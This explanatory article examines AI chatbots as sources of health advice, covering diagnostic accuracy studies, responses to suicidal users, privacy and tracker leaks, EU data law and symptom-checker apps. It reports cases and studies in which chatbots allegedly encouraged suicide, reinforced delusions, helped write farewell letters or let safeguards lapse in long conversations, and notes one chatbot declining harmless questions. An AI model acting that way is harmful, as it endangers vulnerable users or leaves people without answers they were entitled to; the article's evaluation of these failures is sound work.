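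A numbered list of possible illnesses, with the most likely first and reasons for each, should help people who overlook the diagnosis in a long reply, as many of the Oxford participants did. It also discourages the model from presenting one illness as the only possibility. But Rao and colleagues found that the models were worst at listing possible illnesses, and a longer list gives the reader more to misread. In the BMJ Open audit, answers to open questions, which typically called for a list, were also badly wrong much more often than answers to closed ones. The list is probably still worth having, provided that the reader treats it as incomplete.

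If the chatbot gives "pain after a fall" as a reason for suspecting a fracture, a patient who never fell can spot the error without any medical knowledge. But plausible reasons also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. The template leaves open how certain the chatbot should be, and a user may want to ask about it. EbM-Netzwerk, a German-language network for evidence-based medicine, reports that language models' answers to questions about cancer screening hardly ever included uncertainties in the evidence.

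**Urgency.** Patients have good reason to ask how soon to see a doctor, but the reply may be wrong, since the Oxford models misjudged urgency even with complete information. The template also makes things slightly harder because it includes a separate urgency for each diagnosis. For the man in the example, one reply could recommend a routine appointment for a herniated disc, two weeks of patience for a strained muscle and an ambulance for nerve damage. Each item might be correct for its own illness, but he still wouldn't know what to do tonight. This is the reason for requesting one overall recommendation. No trial has tested that request either, but it leaves the reader with fewer choices to make alone.

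Altuna Akalin's group tested language models' choice of specialist separately from diagnosis and urgency, according to Helmholtz's *Can language models such as ChatGPT diagnose diseases?* For most complaints in Germany, the family doctor is the sensible choice, so asking a chatbot which type of doctor to see mainly helps people who would otherwise spend weeks waiting for the wrong specialist. A short checklist of next steps could also help, since some Oxford participants misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's advice. Asking for the checklist explicitly is reasonable because chatbots don't reliably offer one. In the BMJ Open audit, only 28 of ChatGPT's 50 answers contained a caveat or a recommendation to consult an expert, compared with 44 of Gemini's, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*.

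**Plain language.** The same audit found that all five chatbots wrote at the level of a university student, so the template addresses a real fault. The audit did not test whether a sentence in the prompt fixes it, but users can see at once whether it has worked and ask again if it hasn't. They can't see at once whether the next instruction has worked.

The template includes an instruction to stick to the facts and make nothing up. There is little reason to expect this to help much, because a language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones, and the instruction gives it no new way to tell them apart. Denecke listed several ways to reduce invented content, all of them jobs for developers. They can have the program search a set of specialist texts first and use the language model only to word the result (retrieval-augmented generation), or they can train a model for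 one medical purpose. The instruction does no direct harm, but users who type it may trust the reply more.

The American organisation Consumer Reports has a more concrete recommendation, which is to tell the chatbot to rely only on sources such as major medical institutions. This is no guarantee either, because the chatbots in the BMJ Open audit invented or garbled many references. It does give users sources to check, but that helps only if they read them.

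### Who should ask the questions

Even with a good template, patients still have to do the doctor's part of the conversation. Bean thinks chatbots should instead ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. Denecke objects that it is unfair if only people skilled at prompting get adequate answers. The Würzburg team wants developers to show users examples of a good description and program chatbots to request missing details. Microsoft's experimental MAI-DxO already selects its next question, but it gets the answers from a case file rather than a patient.

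Companies are making their chatbots ask more follow-up questions. ChatGPT now asks them about six times as often as the version in the Oxford trial did, according to OpenAI data cited by The Star. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 2 to 12 percent of conversations would fit it as well as a rise from 15 to 90 percent. Users can also ask the chatbot to question them, as the man with the bad back did. That one-sentence request is the only part of the example that might bring out a symptom he hadn't thought worth mentioning.

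## Testing the response to suicidal thoughts

Many people with depression keep suicidal thoughts to themselves unless someone asks. In Stiftung Warentest's depression case, the tester brought them up herself. Dieckmann reports that all five chatbots urged her to get professional help and none would give her information about suicide methods. According to Kurier, Claude did best because it also displayed buttons for calling a crisis service such as Telefonseelsorge. People in Germany can call Telefonseelsorge free at any hour on 0800 111 0 111. The international directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

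With a button, someone in crisis doesn't need to look up a number and is less likely to get a wrong one, such as the Australian emergency number that a model suggested in the Oxford trial.

The testers commented that the industry had "apparently" made improvements after cases became known in which chatbots had reinforced suicidal tendencies. Their caution is justified, because a single test can't show a change. Showing one requires a comparison with older models, which other researchers have made.

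### The cases that became public

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had coached him towards suicide, as IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI denied responsibility and replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. If so, ChatGPT repeatedly did one of the two things that Stiftung Warentest looked for, in the same months in which the parents say it harmed their son. A chatbot can refer someone to help, as it should, and still be unsafe in the rest of the conversation.

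Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. The state of Florida has also sued the company, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Other companies have faced similar accusations. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a BBC report that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service offering conversations with invented characters, encouraged a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself. The paper also cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.

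Much of the public detail comes from the families' complaints, which present one side. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots harm or help people. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3 percent said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those roughly 30 students were judging the effect on themselves, and there was no comparison group. The result is weak evidence of a benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that every such conversation makes things worse.

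### What the companies changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. In September 2025 the company introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. In October it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

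OpenAI measured that improvement itself. It also estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that scale, a chatbot that failed in one of every hundred conversations would fail more than 10,000 people a week, but it would still have a 95 percent chance of passing five test conversations.

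Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to refer them to expert help. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Anthropic told Axios in August 2026 that it had invested in training informed by experts and in classifiers, which scan conversations for signs of a crisis and display offers of help. The buttons that the German tester saw in Claude probably come from such a system. Google was less specific, saying that Gemini "continues to improve".

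Independent researchers have confirmed much of the progress. Transluce, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which made the simulation more realistic than most but also meant that the companies helped with a study of their own products.

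Another research team compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in conversations with a simulated user who was becoming delusional. According to IBTimes UK, the team concluded that the newer model had "effectively reversed" the older one's safety profile, even as the conversations grew longer. Delusions are a different problem from suicidal thoughts, but both tests measure whether a chatbot goes along with a user it should contradict. The result therefore supports the testers' guess about the industry, at least for the most obvious failures.

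### The missing banner in ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health's safeguard for suicidal thoughts worked erratically when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot in early 2026. One of their cases described a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and wanted help. When the description contained only symptoms and history, a banner linking to the American crisis line appeared with all 16 answers. When the researchers added normal blood results, which do not make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous, the banner appeared with none of the 16.

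The researchers then added more cases, for a total of 14 vignettes and 224 answers. The banner appeared for four vignettes, but in none of the 160 answers to the other ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared less reliably for patients who had identified a method than for those who had not.

It is much less certain that the banner appeared less often when the patient had a method in mind than that it appeared inconsistently. It appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and for three of the other eight. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 41 percent of the time. But the drop from 16 out of 16 to none, after an irrelevant addition to the same case, is very unlikely to be chance.

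Even when the banner disappeared, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did so in every answer to both versions of the 27-year-old's case, and the study's physicians accepted this as one of two reasonable levels of urgency. Without the banner, however, a patient who felt worse during the night would have had no number to call on the screen. News reports that quoted Ramaswamy on the vanished banner, such as Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*, could give readers the mistaken impression that the chatbot had ignored the danger.

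Ramaswamy and colleagues think this may be the most consequential failure in their study, because users can't learn when to rely on a safeguard that works unpredictably. The main lesson for Stiftung Warentest's result is that a lot can depend on how a single case is worded. A tester would have reported that the safeguard works after trying only the first version, but that there was none after trying only the second.

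### Questions of graded risk

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues used 30 hypothetical questions related to suicide rather than one case, HealthDay (2025) reports. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times per chatbot, which produced 9,000 answers. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly or declined to.

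Elbarbary and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time and that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones, as the clinicians would have wanted. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. ChatGPT and Claude also gave direct answers to some questions that could help a person harm themselves. Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. This reluctance is safer for dangerous questions, but it also leaves someone with a harmless question, perhaps a worried relative, without an answer.

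The models in that study, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including models from all five companies in the German test. The researchers gave the models 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency and asked how soon each person needed care. Suicidality was one of nine types of problem. Each case was a single message, typically of more than 500 words, that contained every relevant fact.

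The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9 percent) one level less urgent than they were, so the person would have waited a day or two for an assessment. The explanations for these errors often mentioned that the person was getting much worse, but treated this as less serious because a familiar alarm signal, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. The models gave all 23 wrong answers with high stated confidence.

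The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The models correctly judged only about 20 percent of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. People find this middle range hard too. When fifty clinicians rated the same cases, any two of them agreed on a case only 63 percent of the time. Most people would accept a good deal of excessive caution about suicidal thoughts, but someone who is told to go to hospital after confiding a passing dark thought may not confide the next one.

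An answer can urge the user to get help, as all five chatbots did in the German test, and still leave out something a clinician would want in it. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which tested chatbots on cases of depression in old age, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. ChatGPT and Gemini both had a median completeness score of 4, and their better answers scored 5, so their typical answer probably lacked only one element.

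Chatbots built for mental health are not necessarily better. Elbarbary and colleagues describe an evaluation in which none of 29 commercial ones met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. They conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology, and point to a chatbot developed specifically for crises that did well. But the studies in their review date from 2021 to 2025, so they do not reflect the recent improvement in general-purpose models.

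### Indirect hints and long conversations

Stiftung Warentest's tester stated her suicidal thoughts openly, which makes them easier to detect. For a test of AI models by the company mpathic, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful answers.

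Transluce found a related weakness in most models, which were still too willing to help with tasks connected with suicide, such as writing a farewell letter, when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often recommended getting help but supplied the requested text in the same answer. This is some progress, since older models were more likely to supply the text without expressing any concern, but it means testers have to check both parts of an answer. Stiftung Warentest checked for both a refusal and a referral, but only in response to an open request.

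Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, studied longer conversations. They had a language model play six people in crisis, including a teenage boy and girl. It played two versions of each person, one thinking about suicide and one already planning it. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns. Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, from playing down the user's distress to giving dangerous information.

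| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% (range shared with GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% (range shared with Claude) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 28–43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |

Gemini's figure of 4.5 is calculated from the average for the four general-purpose chatbots. GPT-5.5 and Claude each behaved harmfully at least once in almost half of their conversations. A single ill-judged remark in 20 replies was enough for a conversation to count, so this does not mean that they endangered the user in half of them.

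The conversations took place between May and July 2026, so the models are probably close to those in the German test, although Liao and colleagues did not include Meta AI or DeepSeek. Their absolute numbers call for some caution because GPT-5.4 identified the harmful behaviours and was judging a product from its own maker. Six experts approved the definitions it used, but this does not show how accurately it applied them. The differences between the chatbots are too large to be explained entirely by these limitations. For instance, Gemini did as well as Claude at the basic task in Stiftung Warentest's test, but had about three times as many harmful behaviours in Liao and colleagues' longer conversations.

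A person in distress may also return to the subject over days or weeks, sometimes after a refusal. Testers who stop at the first refusal can't know whether the chatbot would keep refusing. The lawsuits concern such prolonged conversations, and OpenAI itself said its safeguards are weakest in long exchanges.

### Young users

An online survey of about 2,500 people aged 16 to 39 in March 2026 indicated that many young people with depression deliberately turn to chatbots such as ChatGPT to talk about their symptoms, according to DocCheck, a website for health professionals. DocCheck writes that this can help because the chatbot is patient, the user can stop at any time, and nobody judges their body language.

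The American organisation Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, nevertheless rated the risk to teenagers as "unacceptable" in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Its testers acknowledged that chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. But they objected that teenagers bring the full range of mental health problems to chatbots, from lasting anxiety to acute crises, and that the programs can't handle all of them safely.

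Companies' protections for minors depend on the companies knowing which users are minors. OpenAI's parental controls work only if parent and child link their accounts, so they don't protect a teenager who uses ChatGPT without logging in.

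## Checking what happens to health data

Data protection is the other main reason Stiftung Warentest recommends chatbots only with reservations. Testers can measure what a chatbot sends to other companies, because that data leaves from their own browser or phone. Nobody outside the provider can see what it does with the text on its servers, so testers have to rely on what the provider tells them.

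According to Kurier, the five chatbots sent hardly any unnecessary data to third parties, but it was unclear how the providers themselves use what people type. Dieckmann adds that data from all five may end up on servers outside Europe, where the rules are weaker. The good result on third parties covers the smaller part of the problem, since the provider receives every word and other companies usually get only fragments.

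### Measuring what goes to other companies

Most websites load small programs from other companies, called trackers, to count visitors, report crashes or measure advertising. A tester can find out what they collect by typing a known sentence into the chatbot, recording all the traffic leaving the browser and searching the recording for that sentence. The search also has to cover disguised forms of the data. For example, trackers often turn an email address into a hash, a string of characters that hides the address but is the same on every website where the person uses that address.

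*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 chatbots this way, using the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared data with at least one third party. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to a Microsoft service that records what visitors see on a page, but Stiftung Warentest tested none of those three. Claude sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which provides its customer support window, even if the user never opened that window.

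Conversation titles are a less obvious way for health data to leak. Many chatbots title the web page after the conversation, for example "Burning when urinating", and trackers routinely read page titles. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, found that 21 of 42 chatbots passed conversation titles to trackers in May 2026 and that nine passed on the user's exact words. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were among the 21 but not the nine.

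The Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks tested nine chatbots in the same month, including all five from the German test. Wannenmacher (2026) summarises the institute's results in *KI-Chatbots*, written for the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama. The table compares what the three teams found on the chatbots' websites.

| Chatbot | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | IMDEA Networks, in Wannenmacher |
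|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversation identifier | Title to Meta, email address to Google | Conversation link and identifiers to Datadog, a monitoring service |
| Claude | Name, email address and a word from the prompt to Intercom | No title or prompt | Conversation links and identifiers to Datadog or Intercom |
| Gemini | No third parties | No title or prompt | Title to Google Analytics |
| Meta AI | No third parties | No title or prompt | Nothing about conversations |
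| DeepSeek | Conversation identifier | Title and email address to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company | Nothing about conversations |

None of the teams found any of the five sending a full prompt to another company, which fits Stiftung Warentest's result. The teams disagree most about DeepSeek. Bekos and colleagues measured from the US east coast and accepted every request for consent, both of which, they point out, affect which trackers a website loads. A user in Germany who refuses optional cookies may therefore be tracked less than their results suggest. Companies also change their trackers often, and OpenAI had removed the ones that collected ChatGPT's titles before the study came out.

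Counting only third parties favours companies that run their own advertising business. When Gemini sends a conversation title to Google Analytics, the title stays within Google, so Jazlan's and Bekos's teams did not count it. A provider can also forward data from its own servers, which a recording of the user's traffic would not show. The measurements are therefore a minimum for what companies share.

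### Health data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Article 9 forbids companies from processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or treatment by someone bound to professional secrecy. In October 2024 the European Court of Justice held that health data includes the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines need no prescription. A description of chest pain that a company can link to a particular person almost certainly counts too.

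A company can often use ordinary personal data without the user's permission by relying on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's. Article 9 contains no such exception for health data. Yet Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives legitimate interests as the legal basis for using chats to improve its models. Google could argue that it isn't looking for health data and warns users not to type anything confidential, but a user who ignores that warning has hardly given explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training despite efforts to keep it out, which suggests that the existing text did not clearly allow this.

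A German doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a criminal offence. A chatbot company does not take on a comparable duty of confidentiality just because someone asks it for medical advice. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the result as a gap between the confidentiality users expect and what they get.

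People keep these rights when their data moves abroad, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But the rights become harder to enforce, and the data may be exposed to foreign authorities. The regulation therefore allows regular transfers mainly when the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately, or when the company has signed standard contract clauses and checked that the country's laws do not make them ineffective.

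The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in July 2023. It lets data go to American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, while transfers to other companies there need the contract clauses. The Court of Justice had struck down two earlier schemes, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence services had too much access to Europeans' data. The EU's General Court upheld the present one in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

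The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China, so a company that sends data there has to show that the data remains protected to a European standard. This is difficult because Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was safe from Chinese authorities when staff in China accessed it.

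### Why German authorities advise against DeepSeek

Kurier reports that German data protection authorities advise against using DeepSeek, and that Chinese authorities may be able to access users' data. DeepSeek's answers are no reason to avoid it, since it came third in the test or shared second place with Claude.

In the most important German case, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp concluded that the company had not shown that German users' data had equivalent protection in China, where users also lack enforceable rights and effective ways to complain.

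On 27 June 2025 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Anyone can submit such a notice, and the platform must then examine it and decide what to do. A notice is weaker than a ban, but it was practical because Apple and Google can remove an app in minutes, while a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office in the EU.

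Neither company announced a removal in the months that followed. The notice did not cover DeepSeek's website, and Stiftung Warentest could still include the chatbot in its test a year later. Italy's authority had gone further in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores.

The warnings are about DeepSeek's own app and website. The company also publishes its models for anyone to download, and a hospital or a European provider can run them on its own computers without sending anything to China.

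### What the companies' rules allow

Outsiders can't see what happens on a provider's servers, so the best available evidence is what each company says it may do with health data. The table shows the rules for free accounts.

| Chatbot | How long the company keeps chats | Does it train models on them? | How to refuse | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, by default | Opt out in the settings | 9 November 2026 |
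| Gemini | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Yes, if "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" | 24 November 2026 |
| Claude | 5 years, or 30 days for users who refuse training | Yes, by default | Opt out in the settings | September 2025 |
| Meta AI | No fixed period | Yes | Objection form for EU users | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No fixed period | Yes, by default | Opt out in the settings | 2025 |

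Some of the information in the last three rows is more than a year old, and companies change these rules, so users should check their settings before typing anything personal. Anthropic, for instance, used to train on chats only if users agreed. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 documents from six developers, it announced in August 2025 that it would train on them unless users refused. Based on the retention periods given by Mireshghallah and Li in *Position* (2025), chats are kept about 60 times as long for a user who overlooks the setting as for one who refuses.

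*User Privacy and Large Language Models* found no clear way for Google or Meta users to opt out of having their chats used for training. But Google's current notice describes one, and Meta has offered Europeans an objection form since 2025. The paper also reports that only Microsoft, which was not in the German test, said it removed names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training on them.

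Human review is probably a more immediate intrusion than the use of chats for training, which worries many people most. Google has reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats to judge whether the answers were poor or harmful. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which helps hide the user's identity unless they have typed a name into the chat. Deleting a chat doesn't remove a copy that a reviewer has already seen.

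The two companies whose current rules are in the table also differ on advertising. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows it to choose advertisements for free users based on the subject of the current chat and, if the user consents, on past chats. Free users can choose a version without advertisements that has tighter usage limits. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks. Even so, someone who has just described symptoms of depression may not want them to influence which advertisements appear.

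### Using the chatbot without an account

Stiftung Warentest's first recommendation is to ask health questions without logging in. At the time of the test, only ChatGPT and Gemini allowed this. Gemini was probably one of the two chatbots with weaknesses, so ChatGPT was probably the only one that both answered well and worked without an account. Claude, which offered the most direct help in the depression case, requires an account.

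If users don't log in, the company has no name or email address to attach to their symptoms. Trackers also can't pick up an email address and use it to connect the conversation with a real person. Bekos and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts also leaked the user's email address. An anonymous conversation also won't appear in an account history that a partner or colleague might open.

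The provider still receives the full text and the IP address, which identifies the internet connection. OpenAI states in its policy that it uses this address to work out the user's general area, and that it stores cookies to remember the preferences of people who aren't logged in. Logging out of ChatGPT also does little to protect the identity of someone who types their name or uploads a laboratory report with their name at the top.

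Staying anonymous has a drawback that the press reports don't mention, because many privacy settings are tied to an account. According to Google's notice, its general privacy policy applies to people who use Gemini while signed out, so they can't assume that the Gemini rules on storage protect them. Having data deleted later is also harder if the company can't tell which conversation was yours. For most people, staying anonymous is still better, because a stored conversation does much less harm when nobody can easily connect it with them.

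### Limiting what the company stores

The foundation also recommends restricting the storage of what you type. The easiest way is to use a temporary or private chat, which keeps the conversation out of the history and usually also turns off memory and the use of the chat for training. Jazlan and colleagues found this option in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but not in Meta AI or DeepSeek.

OpenAI and Google keep temporary chats after the user closes the window, OpenAI for up to 30 days and Google for 72 hours. Google's reviewers may still read its temporary chats for safety reasons. Both companies can keep data for longer when the law requires it. Mireshghallah and Li report that an American court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve users' conversations, including deleted ones. Ordinary users could not override the order through their account settings before it ended that September.

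Temporary chats reduce both what the provider keeps and what other companies receive. When Jazlan's team repeated its test in private mode, it found no names, email addresses, prompts or conversation identifiers going to third parties. The companies present the mode mainly as a way to limit storage and training, so users can't count on this protection lasting.

People who want to keep their history can instead refuse training in the settings, but this applies only from then on. OpenAI says deleting a chat does not remove text it has already separated from the account and used to improve its models. It is therefore safer to change the setting before asking about an illness.

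Rating an answer can undo some of this protection. If someone turns off "Keep activity" in Gemini and then sends feedback, Google may use the previous 24 hours of chats along with the rating, show them to reviewers and keep them for up to three years. After a conversation about a health problem, it is safer not to rate the answers.

### How much medical detail to give

The details users give in the foundation's recommended prompt also make them easier to identify, as the communication researcher Elena Link warned. How much easier depends mainly on how common their illnesses are.

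A rare diagnosis and a few other details can identify a chatbot user who never gave a name. Germany has about half a million men of each age in the mid-forties. If a quarter of them have high blood pressure, a user who mentions his age, sex and blood pressure is one of about 125,000. If he instead mentions an illness that affects one person in 2,000, the EU's upper limit for a rare disease, he is one of about 250. If his IP address also places him in the Berlin area, where roughly one in 23 Germans lives, he is one of about 11. These rough figures assume that the illness is equally common everywhere and at every age.

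For back pain or a bladder infection, a user who stays logged out can get a good answer without giving up much privacy. The user can leave out their name, employer, date of birth and doctor's name, which have no medical use, and "mid-forties" will nearly always do instead of 46. Details that change the advice, such as a pregnancy, a medicine they take or a sudden onset of symptoms, should stay in.

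The choice is harder for people with a rare disease, HIV or a serious mental illness, because the answer may depend on the most sensitive detail. They can ask a general question, such as whether a certain medicine can cause dizziness, without saying that they take it. This protects their privacy better but gives the chatbot less information to base its answer on. If the answer depends on their whole medical history, they have good reason to ask a doctor, who has a legal duty to keep what they say confidential.

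## Choosing between a chatbot, a symptom checker and a doctor

Stiftung Warentest suggests that people who often look for health advice online could switch to a symptom checker. According to Dieckmann, these programs protect data better and in many cases give reliable suspected diagnoses. The suggestion is based on the foundation's own test from early 2025. Other researchers have had more mixed results.

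### How a symptom checker reaches its result

A symptom checker works like a short interview. According to the maker's description of the Symptomate app, reprinted by Similarweb, users say whom the interview is about, add basic details such as age and sex, enter a few symptoms, answer a series of questions and get a list of results.

Ada Health's *Terms and Conditions* describe its app's method as probabilistic reasoning on a knowledge base that medical experts maintain. Such a knowledge base records how common each illness is and how often each symptom occurs with it. In an invented example, a user has a painful calf, and the program asks whether that leg is swollen.

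| Possible cause | Probability before the question | How often it causes swelling | Probability after the answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 70% | 10% | 61% |
| Sciatica | 25% | 4% | 9% |
| Blood clot | 5% | 70% | 30% |

The program multiplies the first two figures in each row (0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 for the strain), then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.115. A strain is still the most likely cause. But a 30 percent chance of a blood clot is a reason to see a doctor immediately, so the advice on urgency has to consider the most dangerous plausible illness as well as the most likely one. The program can pick the next question whose answer would change the list most. Asking whether the calf hurts would be pointless here, because all three causes are painful.

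A chatbot is more flexible because it has no such table or fixed list of questions. It can discuss a doctor's letter or a worry that fits no category, whereas a symptom checker can suggest only the illnesses in its knowledge base.

### The foundation's tests of symptom checkers and skin apps

Ada and Symptomate, both free, came first in the 2025 test with the grade "good". Dieckmann does not give their decimal grades or name the products that did worse. Nothing in the article suggests that the foundation used the same cases for the chatbots, so Ada's grade can't be compared with ChatGPT's five correct diagnoses. The grade may also partly reflect data protection or ease of use.

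The privacy advantage depends on the app. Symptomate's makers advertise it as anonymous, but Ada's app requires a login, according to Healthify's *Ada*, a review from New Zealand. Users of Ada's app therefore can't follow the foundation's main privacy tip for chatbots, which is to stay logged out. According to its American terms, Ada also combines its own system with another company's language model, so users may want to check what data that company receives.

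In an earlier test, published in issue 1/2023, the foundation examined 17 skin-screening apps, nine for iPhones and eight for Android phones, and recommended only AppDoc, which it rated "good". Its users send in pictures of a skin problem, and one of three experienced dermatologists in Heidelberg replies within six hours. Apps that used artificial intelligence were less accurate. One app failed to recognise a melanoma in one of three cases, called it harmless and suggested a check-up within three months. Another misjudged an especially aggressive skin cancer but recommended an examination as soon as possible.

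These details come from Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Online Hautarzt „AppDoc“ ist Testsieger bei Stiftung Warentest*, a press release from the German Cancer Research Center, which led AppDoc's development. The developers themselves reported that the dermatologists' advice made a visit unnecessary in about 70 percent of cases. The test is also four years old. Marvin Kopka of the Technical University of Berlin told Töpfer in October 2026 that AI can be right about simple questions, such as one about a photo of a skin change. But the foundation's testers concluded that no app can replace an examination with a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that dermatologists use.

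### Twelve apps and five language models on the same patients

The best evidence that symptom checkers are the safer choice comes from *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024). The study gave 45 real cases to 12 symptom checkers, five language models and 198 people without medical training.

The team collected 8,794 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. It drew posts at random and kept those that described new symptoms without photos or laboratory values, until the mix of complaints matched what people typically enter into symptom checkers. Two physicians judged how urgent each case was, as in the group's 2026 study of ChatGPT models. The percentages below are consistent with that study's mix of 2 emergencies, 30 cases for a doctor and 13 for self-care.

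| Cases judged correctly | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| Emergencies | 75.0% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| Doctor, but no emergency | 76.4% | 95.3% | 73.2% |
| Self-care | 46.8% | 6.2% | 34.6% |

The apps and language models have almost identical overall scores but differ greatly in how often they recognised self-care cases. The models did so in only 4 of 65 answers, the apps in 73 of 156. The models sent nearly everyone to a doctor, which was right for most of these patients. The difference in the second row could easily be chance, because there were only two emergencies.

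The university's press text, *Dr. KI under the magnifying glass*, exaggerates in saying that ChatGPT classifies almost every case as an emergency or highly urgent. On average, the five models put nearly every case in the middle category, and half of their answers about the emergencies were not urgent enough.

The scoring also favoured the apps. Two students entered every case into every app, and the team counted a case as solved if either student got the correct recommendation. The language models had only one attempt. If the two students' results were independent, an app that was right 27 percent of the time would reach the reported 46.8 percent (1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47). If the students always agreed, the true figure would be 46.8 percent. The apps' real success rate with self-care cases is therefore probably between 27 and 47 percent. That is far above the models' 6 percent, but it may not be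 better than the 35 percent that lay people managed on their own.

The students' results show that users also influence a symptom checker's recommendations. Both students worked from the same texts, but 74 percent of the wrong recommendations one student received were too cautious, compared with 52.5 percent for the other. Set questions help people remember relevant details, but people still have to interpret the questions.

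Textbook cases make chatbots look better against symptom-checker apps. On 45 older, clinician-written cases, the language models were right 57.8 percent of the time and the apps 48.9 percent. Some of that gap may reflect which apps were tested and how old they were, because their textbook results came from an earlier study of 22 products. Stiftung Warentest also tested the chatbots on invented patients with typical symptoms, so their good results don't show that they would beat an app on a real patient's description.

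### Some symptom checkers are much better than others

The type of case also changed the ranking of the apps. Kopka and colleagues ranked them by a score that adjusts for the difficulty of the cases each app could answer. Ada was second on the textbook cases but sixth on the real ones, while Symptomate rose from eleventh to joint third. The two winners of the German test were thus respectable but not outstanding in the Berlin study, where Healthwise and the British NHS 111 did best.

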